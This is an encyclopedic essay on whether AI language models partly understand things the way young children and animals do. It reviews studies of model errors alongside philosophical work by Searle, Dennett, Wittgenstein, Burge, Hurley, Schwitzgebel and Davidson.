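# Limited understanding in children, animals and AI systems: the argument from consistency

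## The argument from consistency and the terms it uses

In the philosophy of mind and of artificial intelligence, the argument from consistency is that anyone who credits young children and animals with partial understanding must, by the same criteria, credit some AI systems with it too. Philosophers and cognitive scientists have made versions of this argument since large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, began to pass tests that psychologists had written for people. Most of their opponents agree that children and animals partly understand some things, but deny that anything follows from this about machines.

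A three-year-old counts aloud to ten correctly, but hands over a fistful of blocks when an adult asks her for four. A dog watches someone hide food behind a box, then goes to that box to look for it. A chatbot explains a rule correctly and then misapplies it.

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) give an example of the chatbot's mistake in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*. They asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to explain an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first line of a verse rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. The model explained the scheme correctly but then produced words that did not rhyme where the scheme required a rhyme. When the researchers asked whether the words rhymed, it correctly answered that they did not. Across seven models and 32 concepts, the definitions were correct 94.2% of the time, but models that had defined a concept correctly failed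 to produce a proper example of it about 40% of the time.

Most people would say that the child understands numbers a little and that the dog understands where its food is. People disagree about the chatbot. Some say it has a patchy grasp of rhyme. Others say it never understood rhyme at all, and that its good explanation only echoed explanations in its training text. The argument from consistency challenges anyone who credits the child and the dog with some understanding but denies that the chatbot has any.

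### The argument step by step

1. Young children and some animals partly understand some things, though their minds work differently from an adult's.
2. What entitles us to say so is that they meet certain criteria.
3. Some AI systems meet those criteria to a similar degree.
4. No further difference between the cases matters.

Therefore those AI systems partly understand some things.

Partial understanding here means real but incomplete understanding. It may cover few cases, include only the most obvious consequences, or fail when circumstances change.

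Premise 1 depends on its clause about minds that work differently. If only adult human minds could understand anything, the dog would understand nothing and the argument could not begin. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025), in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, call the opposite assumption the cognition thesis, the view that cognition can emerge in systems of very different structure if their parts are arranged in the right way. Researchers have extended the vocabulary of cognition from primates and birds to bees and octopuses, and a few have extended it to slime moulds.

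Premise 2 leaves the criteria open, and much of the dispute is over what they should be. Under the criteria researchers already use for animals, an animal can fail some tests of an ability and still be credited with it. In one test of whether dogs keep track of hidden objects, the experimenter puts a reward in a container, moves the container behind a screen, leaves the reward there and then shows the dog the empty container. Dogs do badly at this, and researchers at first concluded that they lack the ability. As Voudouris and colleagues recount, later work found that the container was distracting the dogs, which followed it instead of the food. Studies with several independent measures now suggest that dogs do keep track of hidden objects.

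Premise 3 is a factual claim, and the relevant facts change quickly. Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested models much newer than GPT-4o on rules with nested exceptions, of the form "A is required unless B applies, unless C overrides B". In March 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 decided 61 of 68 cases correctly under an invented statute on spacecraft certification. When the researchers ran each of the seven remaining cases ten more times, the model got none of the 70 right. By April most of those errors had disappeared, under the same model name. The study comes from a company that promotes a competing rule engine and so has a motive to look for failures, but it also reports that most of them disappeared. A case against machine understanding that rests on a particular mistake will probably become outdated.

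Premise 4 raises most of the philosophical questions, because it rules out every difference that might matter, including having a living body, a childhood, an evolutionary history or a brain.

Strictly, the four premises support a weaker conclusion than the one above. Premises 2 and 3 concern what entitles people to call something understanding, so it follows only that we are about as entitled to credit those AI systems with partial understanding as we are to credit the child and the dog, though we could be wrong in both cases.

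The argument therefore depends on what a person already accepts. It has no force against someone who thinks that toddlers and dogs understand nothing, and it includes no theory of what understanding is. In *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025) ask critics whether they apply the same standards to language models as to humans, and say openly that they are not making a positive case for cognition in the models. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) go further. They take from Alan Turing the principle that machines should face the same standards as humans and animals, all else being equal. They treat a mental description as the reasonable default for anything that behaves as though it had a mind, until someone produces a reason against it.

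The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made an informal version of the argument possible when he listed GPT-3's blunders as evidence that it had no model of the world. In *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, the blogger Scott put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who scored 73% to GPT-3's 63%. If errors of this sort show that understanding is absent in GPT-3, they show that it is absent in the child too. The exchange illustrates the form of the argument, though one child and a handful of questions prove nothing about children in general, and GPT-3 is long obsolete.

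### Ways to resist it, and the argument in reverse

The bluntest reply is to reject premise 1 and deny that children or animals understand anything. This view has a distinguished history when applied to animals, but it is hard to hold about a three-year-old who talks, asks for things and corrects her parents, and few people do. A critic can also dispute the facts in premise 3 by saying that no AI system yet does as well as the child or the dog on the criteria that matter.

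The more tempting option is to change the criteria, which would then apply to everyone. If understanding a rule required being able to explain it as well as apply it, for instance, dogs would be excluded along with chatbots, because a dog cannot explain anything. Students of animal behaviour already face the problem of unequal standards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Cognition* (2021) records the complaint of some philosophers that research on animals has to meet a higher standard than research on humans, and that scientists who work with animals sometimes have to answer general sceptical doubts.

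A critic can still challenge premise 4 by keeping the usual criteria for children and animals and naming a difference that makes them weaker evidence of understanding, or no evidence at all, in machines. Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, credited animals as well as humans with minds, but denied that running a program could ever be enough for understanding. Mancoridis and colleagues propose a narrower difference. They argue that exams work on people because people misunderstand things in few and predictable ways. For example, someone who believes that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way. If a language model can misunderstand in ways that no human does, an answer that would show that a pupil understands is not enough to show that the model does.

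A critic who points to a difference must also explain why it matters. Grzankowski and colleagues discuss the remark that a language model is "just" multiplying matrices. Human behaviour can also be described in terms of neurons, yet hardly anyone infers from this that humans have no beliefs. Anyone who makes the remark about machines must either draw the same conclusion about people or explain why a low-level description rules out a mental one only for machines.

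People can respond to a single result in several of these ways. In *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?*, Trott, Jones and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-3 and several hundred people short stories in which one character puts a book in a box and another moves it to a basket, sometimes while the first is watching and sometimes while he is away. The task is to work out where the first character will look for the book or think it is. Psychologists use this false-belief task to find out whether children understand that others can be mistaken, and they have tried versions on infants and apes. GPT-3 favoured the right place in 74.5% of the stories, compared with 82.7% for people. One response is to accept the result and grant GPT-3 a less developed form of the ability. Another is to hold that a machine cannot have the ability, in which case GPT-3's success counts against the test. A third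 is to keep the test for humans and say that GPT-3 succeeds by other means. Trott and colleagues endorse none of these readings, though they note that no behavioural evidence could settle the question for someone who rules machines out in advance.

Ruling machines out in advance also reverses the argument. Suppose someone is certain that no AI system understands anything, but accepts that some meet the criteria and can find no relevant difference between them and the infant or the ape. Then meeting the criteria cannot be enough to show understanding, and the case for the infant and the ape, which rests on the same criteria, loses its support. Hussain and colleagues use a similar reversal against people who dismiss language models as mere predictors of the next word. Several prominent theories describe the human brain as a prediction machine too, so a critic who thinks prediction cannot give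 rise to cognition ought to question whether humans have it.

They mean this as a reason to drop the dismissal, but a critic could accept the consequence without contradiction. The reversed argument would remove one reason for thinking that dogs understand, though it would not prove that they understand nothing. A person's choice between the two arguments depends on whether they are more confident that the dog understands or that the chatbot does not.

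Past judgements help only modestly here. Asterisk's *Are We Smart Enough to Know How Smart AIs Are?* recounts errors in both directions. In the 1880s George Romanes, a friend of Darwin's, wrote of scorpions that attempted suicide and foxes that took revenge. Behaviourists reacted against such stories and for decades treated talk of animal minds as unscientific, until field and laboratory work made that position untenable.

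### Descartes, Hume and Darwin

Philosophers had a similar dispute about animals long before computers. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Minds*, René Descartes had two reasons for denying thought and reason to animals: they never put signs together to declare their thoughts, and their skills do not carry over to new situations. Reason, he wrote in 1637, is a "universal instrument", so a creature that outdoes humans at one task and is helpless at many others must be acting without it. (Critics of AI now make nearly the same complaint about chatbots.) In places he seems to conclude that animals are machines with no mind at all, though some scholars doubt that he went so far. David Hume argued in 1739 that animals behave much as people do when people act on associations learned from experience, so the same kind of cause is at work in both. He thought no truth more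 evident than that animals have thought and reason, but by reason he meant little more than an instinct for associating ideas. In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Charles Darwin held that the difference between human minds and those of the higher animals, though great, is one of "degree and not of kind", and that countless small gradations fill the interval between the lowest fish and the apes. He expected such gradations because humans and other animals share a common descent, a reason that does not extend to chatbots.

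### Understanding and related terms

Understanding has no agreed definition, as *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) points out in its survey of the debate. It quotes one influential definition by Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer, who describe understanding as causal knowledge about concepts and the relations among them. Asking what exactly someone understands clears up much confusion.

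Understanding a word means knowing what it applies to. The three-year-old can say "four" at the right point in the sequence without knowing which heaps of blocks have four in them. Understanding a fact means believing it and being able to use it, as the dog does with the location of the food, without any words. Understanding how to do something is a skill, and the evidence for it is performance. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle separated knowing that something is the case from knowing how to do something, and *Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026) applies his distinction to language models in a game of market competition. GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, described a correct strategy about 30% of the time and acted correctly on its knowledge once in 135 judgements. The newer GPT-5-mini did better, and in one condition it acted correctly as often as it described a correct strategy.

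Computer scientists call this the knowing-doing gap. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as a model being able to write out the right algorithm for a problem but not execute it, and adds that the model can get round this by having an ordinary program run the algorithm. Not every instance is a failure to understand. In *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026), a test on cancer cases, models mentioned the right next step in their reasoning and then decided otherwise in 3.1% to 9.1% of items. Often the guideline allowed two or three treatments, and the model listed the right one but asked for more information before choosing, as a cautious doctor might.

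A concept lets someone sort things into kinds. Mancoridis and colleagues treat it as a set of rules that describe objects. "Haiku" is a concept because its rules divide all poems into haikus and the rest, while the year of Abraham Lincoln's birth is a single fact, not a concept. A person who has a concept can define it, recognise new instances and create their own.

Intentionality is the property of being about something, as a belief about a cat is about the cat. Despite its name, it has no special connection with intending to act. A sentence in a cookbook is about soup only because people read it that way, whereas a cook's thought is about soup even if nobody interprets it. Part of the dispute over chatbots is whether their states are more like the thought or the sentence.

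A large language model is an AI system that developers train to predict text and then to answer questions, reason and act. The later training often uses people's ratings of the model's answers, or tasks whose answers a program can check.

"Weak AI" has two senses. Searle, who introduced the contrast with "strong AI", used it for the view that computers are useful tools for studying the mind. He used "strong AI" for the view that a computer with the right program literally is a mind. Both of his terms name theses rather than kinds of machine. In popular writing, however, "weak AI" often means a system that can do only one sort of thing, also called narrow AI, such as a chess program that cannot play checkers. "Limited AI system" is a less confusing name for a machine whose abilities are narrow, unreliable or uneven. Today's large language models can converse about almost anything, so they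 are limited mainly in being unreliable and uneven.

None of these terms settles whether a system has experiences. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) argues that current models have substantial functional understanding, such as systematic generalisation and multi-step reasoning, in bounded domains. It also argues that they lack the features that would support human-like, experiential understanding, including a body and learning that continues through use. Grzankowski and colleagues similarly think that behaviour can justify talk of a language model's knowledge, beliefs and desires, but they ask for much greater caution about consciousness. Philosophers disagree over whether understanding requires consciousness. If it does, a machine's lack of consciousness would be the sort of difference that premise 4 rules out, but the critic would still have to show that the machine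 lacks it.

Moral status is separate from understanding. A being has moral status if its interests count for their own sake, and many philosophers tie that to sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. A newborn baby has moral status even though it understands almost nothing, and a program could partly understand rhyme without having any interests.

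## What it means to understand something partly

Most people in this dispute agree that a three-year-old understands numbers only partly, but they disagree about what that means. Some think understanding lies on a continuous scale that begins near nothing, so the only question about a creature or machine is how much it has. Others accept a scale but think a thing must first qualify for a place on it, and otherwise understands nothing. A third group doubts that there is a single scale, because they think understanding comes in several kinds. Admitting that a chatbot gets some things right concedes a good deal about its understanding if the scale is continuous, but perhaps nothing if the chatbot must first qualify.

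### A continuous scale

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued in Big Think's *Who's Your Daddy* that understanding lies on a continuous scale. His example is a five-year-old who says "Daddy is a doctor". She may not be able to tell a doctor from a quack, or know that doctors must pass examinations and hold a licence, and she probably does not fully know what a daddy is. Still, she can answer when someone asks what her father does, and she may well expect him to know about cut knees. Dennett concluded that belief comes in degrees because comprehension does, and that a person can "sort of" believe something.

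Dennett means "sort of" as a serious qualifier of how much the girl knows about what she believes. Confidence also comes in degrees, but it is a separate matter, and she may be as certain of this as of anything. As she grows up, her concepts will mature and the same sentence will express a fuller belief. Dennett doubts that anyone ever believes anything "full bore". An adult who hesitates over whether a dentist is a doctor also falls short of that.

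If Dennett is right, it is a mistake to insist that a chatbot either understands rhyme or does not. But a vague boundary can still have clear cases on either side. Nobody can say how many hairs a man must lose before he is bald, yet a man with a full head of hair is clearly not bald. The girl's case is good evidence that slight understanding still counts as understanding, but it leaves open whether some things have none.

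### The Chinese room and the threshold

Searle thought that computers have no understanding. His target was a program by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burnt to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. People say that he did not eat the hamburger, although that detail is not in the story. Schank's program could give the same answer because it stored a description of what usually happens in restaurants. Enthusiasts claimed that the program literally understood the story, and that it explained how people understand stories too.

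Searle imagines himself locked in a room. He knows no Chinese and might not even be able to tell Chinese writing from Japanese. People outside give him a batch of Chinese writing, then a second batch with rules in English for matching it to the first. They then give him a third batch, with further rules for choosing which Chinese symbols to hand back. He follows all the rules by identifying symbols purely by their shapes. He doesn't know that the people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions, or that they call what he hands back answers and the English rules a program.

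In time the man in the room becomes so good at following the rules, and the programmers so good at writing them, that nobody outside can tell his Chinese answers from a native speaker's. He answers questions about English stories equally well, but he understands those stories and doesn't understand a word of the Chinese ones. He has done everything a computer does when it runs the program, and the computer has nothing that he lacked, so Searle concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding.

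Critics told Searle that understanding has degrees and levels, and that whether someone understands is sometimes a matter for decision. He agreed ("of course, of course") but said this had nothing to do with the point. He understands stories in English, less well in French, even less well in German, and not at all in Chinese. His car and his adding machine understand nothing, because "they are not in that line of business". We do say that an automatic door knows when to open, but Searle considers this a metaphor that comes naturally because our tools serve our purposes. He writes that the computer's understanding is "zero", rather than partial like his understanding of German.

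The fact that understanding comes in degrees therefore does not by itself support the argument from consistency. Searle accepts that fact without weakening his own position. People speak French well, badly or barely, but it does not follow that a table speaks a little French. Anyone who claims that a chatbot partly understands needs a separate reason to think that it has a smaller amount of what the child has.

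A chatbot's mistakes do not support Searle's Chinese room argument. The man in the room makes no mistakes and still understands no Chinese, so on this view a flawless chatbot would understand no more than one that makes mistakes. People who cite a model's mistakes as proof that it understands nothing are making a different argument.

The most familiar objection to the Chinese room is the systems reply, which Searle associates with Berkeley. Its proponents say that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the ledger of rules, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers by imagining that the man memorises the ledger, does the calculations in his head and works outdoors. The man would then contain the whole system, Searle argues, and still understand no Chinese.

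The objector may say that the man's head now contains two subsystems, one for each language. Searle replies that they are not remotely alike, because the English one knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". He adds that the only reason to think a second subsystem understands is that it gives good answers, and whether good answers are enough is what is in dispute.

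That complaint is fair, but Searle's own step from "the man does not understand" to "nothing in the man understands" is open to doubt. A person's visual system can work out how far away a cup is by comparing the images in the two eyes, even if the person has no idea how to do the calculation. So a person's ignorance is a poor guide to what goes on inside him. The thought experiment is a strong argument that a person can follow rules for a language without understanding it, but a weaker argument that the whole system understands nothing.

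One can also believe in a threshold but put it somewhere else, as the philosopher Susan Hurley does in *Making sense of animals*. She holds that to act on reasons of its own, an agent must be able to try different means to the same end, and must be able to make a mistake, as opposed to merely pursuing a different end. She thinks many animals qualify and a thermostat does not. Her threshold concerns what a creature can do and how it relates to its surroundings, and a creature can pass it without language.

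### Several kinds of understanding

Mitchell and Krakauer (2022), in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, consider whether it is a mistake to treat understanding as a single thing. They compare human understanding to a scientific theory. Astronomers replaced Ptolemy's epicycles with Kepler's ellipses, and then with Newton's concise account of the planets in terms of gravity. In daily life, people similarly form small causal models from a few examples. Language models instead learn statistical correlations on an enormous scale. BERT, an early Google model, came close to human scores at choosing which of two statements fitted an argument. When other researchers removed the clues given by words such as "not", its performance fell to roughly the level of guessing.

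BERT had found a shortcut, but Mitchell and Krakauer ask whether that word would still fit correlations so rich that they gave a system every ability that understanding gives a person. They suggest that AI research may have produced "new modes of understanding", members of a "larger zoo of related concepts", each suited to different problems as species are suited to different environments. If so, statistical models would do best where there is a vast store of recorded knowledge, and human understanding where knowledge is limited but causal mechanisms are strong. Mitchell and Krakauer also take seriously the view that such systems are not the sort of thing that can understand, and the opposite view that they form compressed theories much as people do.

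If there are several kinds of understanding, asking whether a chatbot understands more than a three-year-old may be as pointless as asking whether a bat's hearing is better than a dog's sense of smell. The conclusion of the argument from consistency then becomes easier to accept but less interesting, because a critic can grant that chatbots have their own kind of understanding and say that the dispute was about another kind. But a dog's understanding of where its food is presumably also differs in kind from an adult human's, and few people refuse to call it understanding for that reason.

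Moore (2022), in *Language Models Understand Us, Poorly*, prefers not to apply the word "understand" to machines yet. He compares three accounts of understanding human language. In the first, understanding is a fixed mapping from words to meanings, and its proponents often imply that only humans have access to the meanings. In the second, understanding is reliable communication, so a gigantic table listing a sensible reply to every possible input would count as understanding. Moore prefers the third, in which a listener understands if the words produce an internal representation similar enough to the one the speaker intended. On this account, someone who blurts out the right answer without thinking has not understood. Reliable behaviour is necessary for understanding but may not be sufficient.

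Moore points out that people rarely check each other's representations because they assume that other people's minds work like their own, which they cannot assume about a chatbot. He grants that models "understand parts of language", though not in the way that humans understand one another, and he heads this passage with the formula that "sorta understands" does not equal "understands". Part of his concern is practical, because a machine with unfamiliar representations will make mistakes that nobody expects. He and Dennett are closer than they seem, since both allow that understanding can be partial. Moore mainly wants people to keep the "sorta" when they talk about machines.

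### Breadth, depth and flexibility

Understanding can be incomplete in breadth, meaning that it covers only some cases. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein imagines a pupil learning to write out the natural numbers. The pupil copies 0 to 9, sees how the pattern recurs and begins to continue by himself. Wittgenstein thinks nobody can state how far the pupil must get before his teacher may say he has mastered the system, though one success in a hundred attempts would clearly be too few. Later the teacher asks for a series that goes up by two. The pupil passes every test up to 1000, then writes 1004, 1008, 1012, and insists that he is going on in the same way. However many right answers he gives, they fit more than one rule. Claude Opus 4.6 showed a similar pattern on the invented spacecraft statute, getting most cases right and the same seven wrong every time.

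The more links someone grasps between a concept and others, the more deeply they understand it. Burge (1979), in *Individualism and the mental*, describes a patient who knows a good deal about arthritis, including that he has had it for years, that stiff joints are a symptom, and that it is better to have than liver cancer. He also believes that it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him that this is impossible, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The patient is surprised, gives up his view and asks what might be wrong with his thigh.

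Burge then imagines the same man, with the same body, history and sensations, in a community where people also use the word "arthritis" for various other rheumatoid ailments. There the man makes no mistake about the word when he talks about his thigh, and he has no thoughts about arthritis, since none of his words means arthritis. Burge concludes that what a person thinks depends partly on the people around him. Many philosophers rejected this at first, but according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Tyler Burge*, few still denied it by the early 21st century.

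The patient is wrong about what arthritis is, but he still has beliefs about arthritis, since otherwise the doctor could not have corrected them. If the same holds for Dennett's five-year-old, she fully has the belief that her father is a doctor, even though she has a poor idea of what a doctor is. That would count against Dennett's view that belief and comprehension rise and fall together. Some minimum understanding must still be required, because it would be hard to say that a man had beliefs about arthritis if he thought it was a kind of pasta.

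Burge begins with a rational patient who already has many thoughts, and shows that some of them can be about arthritis even though he only partly understands what arthritis is. A chatbot's words, like the patient's, get their meanings from a community of speakers, but we would need a further argument to show that a chatbot has thoughts because it uses the word "arthritis".

Understanding is flexible to the extent that it carries over from one setting to another. Hurley argues that animals can have "islands of practical rationality", reasons for acting that are available to them in one context but not in another. One of her examples is Sheba, a chimpanzee whom the researcher Sarah Boysen had taught the numerals 1 to 4. When Sheba pointed to one of two dishes of candies, another chimpanzee received the candies in that dish and Sheba received the rest. She kept pointing to the fuller dish, so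 she kept getting less. When numerals replaced the candies, she immediately began to choose the smaller number, at a rate well above chance. When the candies returned, she went back to choosing the larger amount.

Sheba may have understood the rule all along and been unable to stop herself pointing at the bigger heap. Young children have similar trouble. In one task a child can see which of two boxes holds chocolate, and gets the chocolate only by pointing to the empty one. Children under three kept pointing to the chocolate. In a later study, three-year-olds did better when they used an arrow on a dial instead of a finger. Hurley leans towards the view that the numerals gave Sheba a reason she did not otherwise have. Her evidence is a later experiment with five chimpanzees, in which one dish held candies and the other a numeral. Three of them did as well as they had with two numerals, though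 one would expect candies to be especially tempting beside a numeral. She does not consider the matter settled, and uses the case mainly to show what an island would look like.

A single animal can also be flexible in one behaviour and inflexible in another, depending on what has changed. If sugar comes to make rats ill, they immediately become less keen to approach the place where it arrives, but they keep pressing a lever for it until they have encountered the sugar again. If pressing the lever stops producing food, they press less, but they keep approaching the feeding place even when approaching means they don't get the food.

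People also show an ability in some contexts and not in others. The psychologist Peter Wason showed people four cards, marked D, F, 3 and 7, and asked which they must turn over to test the rule that a card with D on one side has 3 on the other. The answer is D and 7. Between 90% and 95% of people get it wrong, including people trained in logic. Most do well, however, when the rule is that anyone who takes a benefit must meet a requirement, and the task is to catch cheats. Hurley does not infer that people lack the general ability, because their language can provide evidence that they have it and are not using it. Chatbots can also say a lot about rules, so someone who makes this allowance for people needs a reason not to make it for a chatbot that shows a skill only some of the time.

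Breadth, depth and flexibility do not have to go together. GPT-4o could define a rhyme scheme and judge whether two words rhymed, but still failed to produce the rhyme. Sheba, the chimpanzee, could not have explained anything, but she acted on the rule at once when the dishes held numerals. Combining such abilities into a single score requires deciding how much each one counts, and no weighting is obviously correct. Sterelny raises a more radical worry in *Charting control-space*. He agrees with Hurley that a great deal lies between a creature of habit and a full intentional agent, but doubts that the everyday vocabulary of beliefs and intentions is the right way to describe it. If he is right, "does it understand?" may be a poor question to ask about the chimpanzee as well as the chatbot.

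### In-between believing

Schwitzgebel's account of belief in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (2000) gives us reason to expect uneven abilities of this sort. He argues that believing there is beer in the fridge means matching a certain pattern closely enough. Someone who matches it will tend to say that there is beer, look in the fridge when she wants one, feel surprised if it is gone and conclude that the fridge is not empty. No single tendency is necessary or sufficient. Someone with all of these tendencies has the belief and someone with none of them lacks it, but many people have only some.

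*In Between (2001)* argues that states between believing something and failing to believe it are common. One of Schwitzgebel's examples is Ellen, who studied Spanish for four years and sincerely agrees that all Spanish nouns ending in "a" are feminine. Yet she correctly uses words like "anarquista" as masculine when the anarchist is a man, and she would withdraw the generalisation if such a word came to mind. Schwitzgebel thinks her attitude to the rule is one of these in-between states. It differs from being 60% confident, because she would assert the rule with complete assurance in some situations and reject it with equal assurance in others.

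How best to describe someone who partly understands something depends on the purpose. A child studying for a test remembers that the Pilgrims landed at Plymouth Rock in 1620, but is unsure whether Pilgrims were religious refugees, warriors or Native Americans. It is fair to say she believes the Pilgrims landed there in 1620 if the aim is to predict her mark in a quiz on dates, but not if the aim is to predict whether she will infer that Europeans landed there. Her state of mind is the same in both cases, and Schwitzgebel thinks that once someone has described all her tendencies, there is no further fact about what she really believes.

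A list of what a chatbot tends to do may not settle whether it understands, because Schwitzgebel's pattern also includes experiences, such as feeling surprise or silently telling oneself that there is beer. A chatbot without experiences would lack that whole part of the pattern, and might be an in-between case at best, however well it answered. The man in the Chinese room is much further from the pattern for understanding a story. He doesn't picture a hamburger when he handles the symbol for one, and he could not tell an English speaker what the story was about. One can therefore agree with Searle that the man doesn't understand the story without accepting that all understanding begins at a sharp threshold.

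### The first word a pupil reads

Even where someone plainly has an ability, it may be impossible to say when it began. Wittgenstein discusses this in sections 156 and 157 of *Philosophical Investigations*, using the example of reading. He counts saying written words aloud, writing from dictation, copying out print and playing from a score as reading, and leaves aside whether the reader understands any of it. He imagines a teacher training people to serve as reading machines. An untrained pupil looks at a word and makes a sound that happens to be roughly right. A bystander says the pupil is reading, but the teacher says it was an accident. The pupil keeps getting words right, and after a while the teacher says he can read.

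Whether the teacher was wrong about that early word depends on which word the pupil really read first. Wittgenstein replies that it makes no sense here to ask which word was first unless someone defines it, for example as the first word in the first run of fifty that the pupil reads correctly.

If reading were a particular feeling, the pupil could answer the question by reporting when he first had it. But Wittgenstein imagines a drug that gives a fluent reader the feeling of reciting by heart while he reads aloud from a text he has never seen. He asks whether we should then say that the man is not really reading.

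The question of which word was read first would also have an answer for a machine that turned marks into sounds as a pianola, a mechanical piano, turns a perforated roll into music. The answer would be the first word the machine read after someone had connected certain parts with wires. With the living pupil, "reading" meant reacting to written signs in certain ways, and the teacher could apply the word without knowing of any mechanism. Perhaps a better knowledge of the brain would reveal when the reading connection formed. Wittgenstein asks what anyone knows about this, and suspects that people are sure there must be such a moment because they find that kind of explanation so convincing.

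A large language model is a machine, but it acquires its abilities more as the pupil does. Its answers improve as training adjusts a vast set of numbers in small steps, rather than when an engineer connects a wire that lets it rhyme. There may be no first rhyme that it understood. Engineers can, however, save copies of the model throughout its training and look for changes inside it, which a teacher can't do with a child. If they found an abrupt change, they could choose to date the model's understanding from that point, as one could with the pianola. They would then be judging the model by its mechanism, while teachers still judge pupils by what they do.

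## Whether understanding requires language

The American philosopher Donald Davidson gave the best-known modern argument against premise 1. He held that a creature without language has no beliefs. If he is right, the dog that goes to the box does not understand, even slightly, that its food is there, and neither dogs nor babies are examples of partial understanding.

Davidson's claim in "Rational Animals" (1982) is about propositional attitudes, which are states such as believing, wanting and fearing whose content we give with a "that" clause, as in "she believes that it is raining". He did not deny that animals perceive things, learn and find their way about. But people constantly use "that" clauses to explain what animals do, which seems to count against his claim.

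### The dog and the oak tree

The philosopher Norman Malcolm told a story to show that dogs think. A dog chases the neighbour's cat towards an oak tree, but at the last moment the cat swerves and disappears up a nearby maple. The dog doesn't see this, so it rears up against the oak, paws at the trunk and barks into the branches. Malcolm says that people watching from a window would say, "He thinks that the cat went up that oak" (quoted in Notes from the Wired, *Rational Animals by Donald Davidson*, 2025).

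The story is persuasive because the dog is mistaken. If the cat had been in the oak, we could have said that the dog was just reacting to the cat. Since the cat is in the maple, we have to mention where the dog takes it to be. Malcolm didn't suppose that the dog put this into words. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought that a dog can think that the cat is in the tree even though the thought "the cat is in the tree" cannot occur to it.

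Davidson replied by asking what exactly the dog is supposed to believe. If the oak is the oldest tree around, did the dog think that the cat went up the oldest tree? Such questions usually have answers when they are about people. Someone may believe that Benjamin Franklin invented bifocals without believing that the first postmaster general of the United States did, although they were the same man, and we can find out by asking. Nothing the dog does seems to favour "the oak" over "the oldest tree" or "the tallest object in the yard". Davidson concluded that we have no right to draw such fine distinctions without something we can interpret as speech.

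Davidson wanted to weaken our confidence in what we say about dogs. Some critics took him to mean that if we cannot tell what a creature thinks, it does not think. Davidson denied relying on this principle, which would make for a poor argument because a thought may exist even if nobody can identify it.

Stephen Stich was more sympathetic to the idea of animal belief, but the same difficulty troubled him. In "Do Animals Have Beliefs?" (1979) he noted that a dog's inner states seem to function as beliefs, since they combine with its desires to produce sensible behaviour. But we normally identify a belief by its content, and the dog's concepts are so unlike ours that no English sentence seems to give that content correctly. A chapter in a collection edited by Lurz (2009) describes the resulting tension. Most people believe that many animals think, but also that nobody can reliably say exactly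 what an animal is thinking on a particular occasion.

The Australian philosopher David Armstrong replied that a report of a belief can either convey how the believer thinks of something or only identify, in our own words, what the belief is about. We can say that a baby wants the Ming vase without implying that she has heard of the Ming dynasty. Similarly, when we say "the dog believes that the cat is up the oak", we can identify the animal and the tree without specifying how the dog thinks of them. Armstrong thought that we ordinarily talk about animals' beliefs in this second way.

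He and others added that research could tell us more about how the dog categorizes things. If the dog would bark just as readily up a telephone pole that the cat had climbed, his category is probably closer to "tall thing that cats go up" than to "tree". We could then invent a word for that category and use it to describe his beliefs.

Even after such research, several descriptions might fit equally well. Ludwig (2011), in *Triangulation Triangulated*, argues that this would not show that the dog has no belief, and he borrows an analogy from Davidson himself. The choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit is arbitrary, but a room still has a temperature. Our concepts have more connections with one another than a dog's do, so there may be many adequate ways to match ours to the dog's. On this view, the dog's belief doesn't distinguish some things that our sentences distinguish, which is a natural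 way for understanding to be partial.

### The network of beliefs

Armstrong's reply assumes that we can say what the dog's belief is about. Davidson also denied this. He argued that believing something is a tree requires many general beliefs about trees, such as that they grow, need soil and water, and can burn. A belief about a cat requires beliefs such as that cats are solid, last through time, are alive and move by themselves. Davidson had no fixed list of required beliefs, but he thought that a creature with very few of them would give us no reason to say that its belief was about a cat rather than a cat's surface or appearance. He also thought that only speech could show us that a creature had enough of them.

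It is hard to dispute that having a belief about something requires some other knowledge. Burge's patient could be wrong about arthritis and still have beliefs about it, but only because he knew a good deal else. Davidson made the much stronger claim that a belief about a thing requires "endless true beliefs" about it. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that no two people share all their background beliefs, so if all of a person's beliefs together determined what each one was about, no two people could have beliefs about the same thing.

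Davidson could say that a large overlap is enough. But then the question is how much, and the dog has some. The dog expects cats to run when he chases them, to go up trees and to be out of reach once there. He doesn't know that cats are mammals or that trees need water, but neither do many small children.

### Believing and having the concept of belief

Davidson's main argument would exclude the dog even if he had thousands of connected expectations. It has two premises:

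- To have a belief, a creature must have the concept of belief.
- To have the concept of belief, a creature must have language.

Davidson supported the claim that believers need the concept of belief with an example about surprise. Suppose you believe there is a coin in your pocket, and you reach in and find nothing. You are surprised, but you would not have been if you had no belief about the coin. Davidson thought that being surprised involves realising that your belief was false, which is a belief about a belief. It therefore requires what he called the concept of objective truth, the idea that things are a certain way whatever anyone thinks.

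Language would provide the idea of an objective world, because two people who talk to each other must each take the other to be speaking about a world they share, and each will sometimes find that the other sees it differently. But Davidson needed to show that only language could provide this idea. He admitted that he had no proof and offered an analogy with surveying instead.

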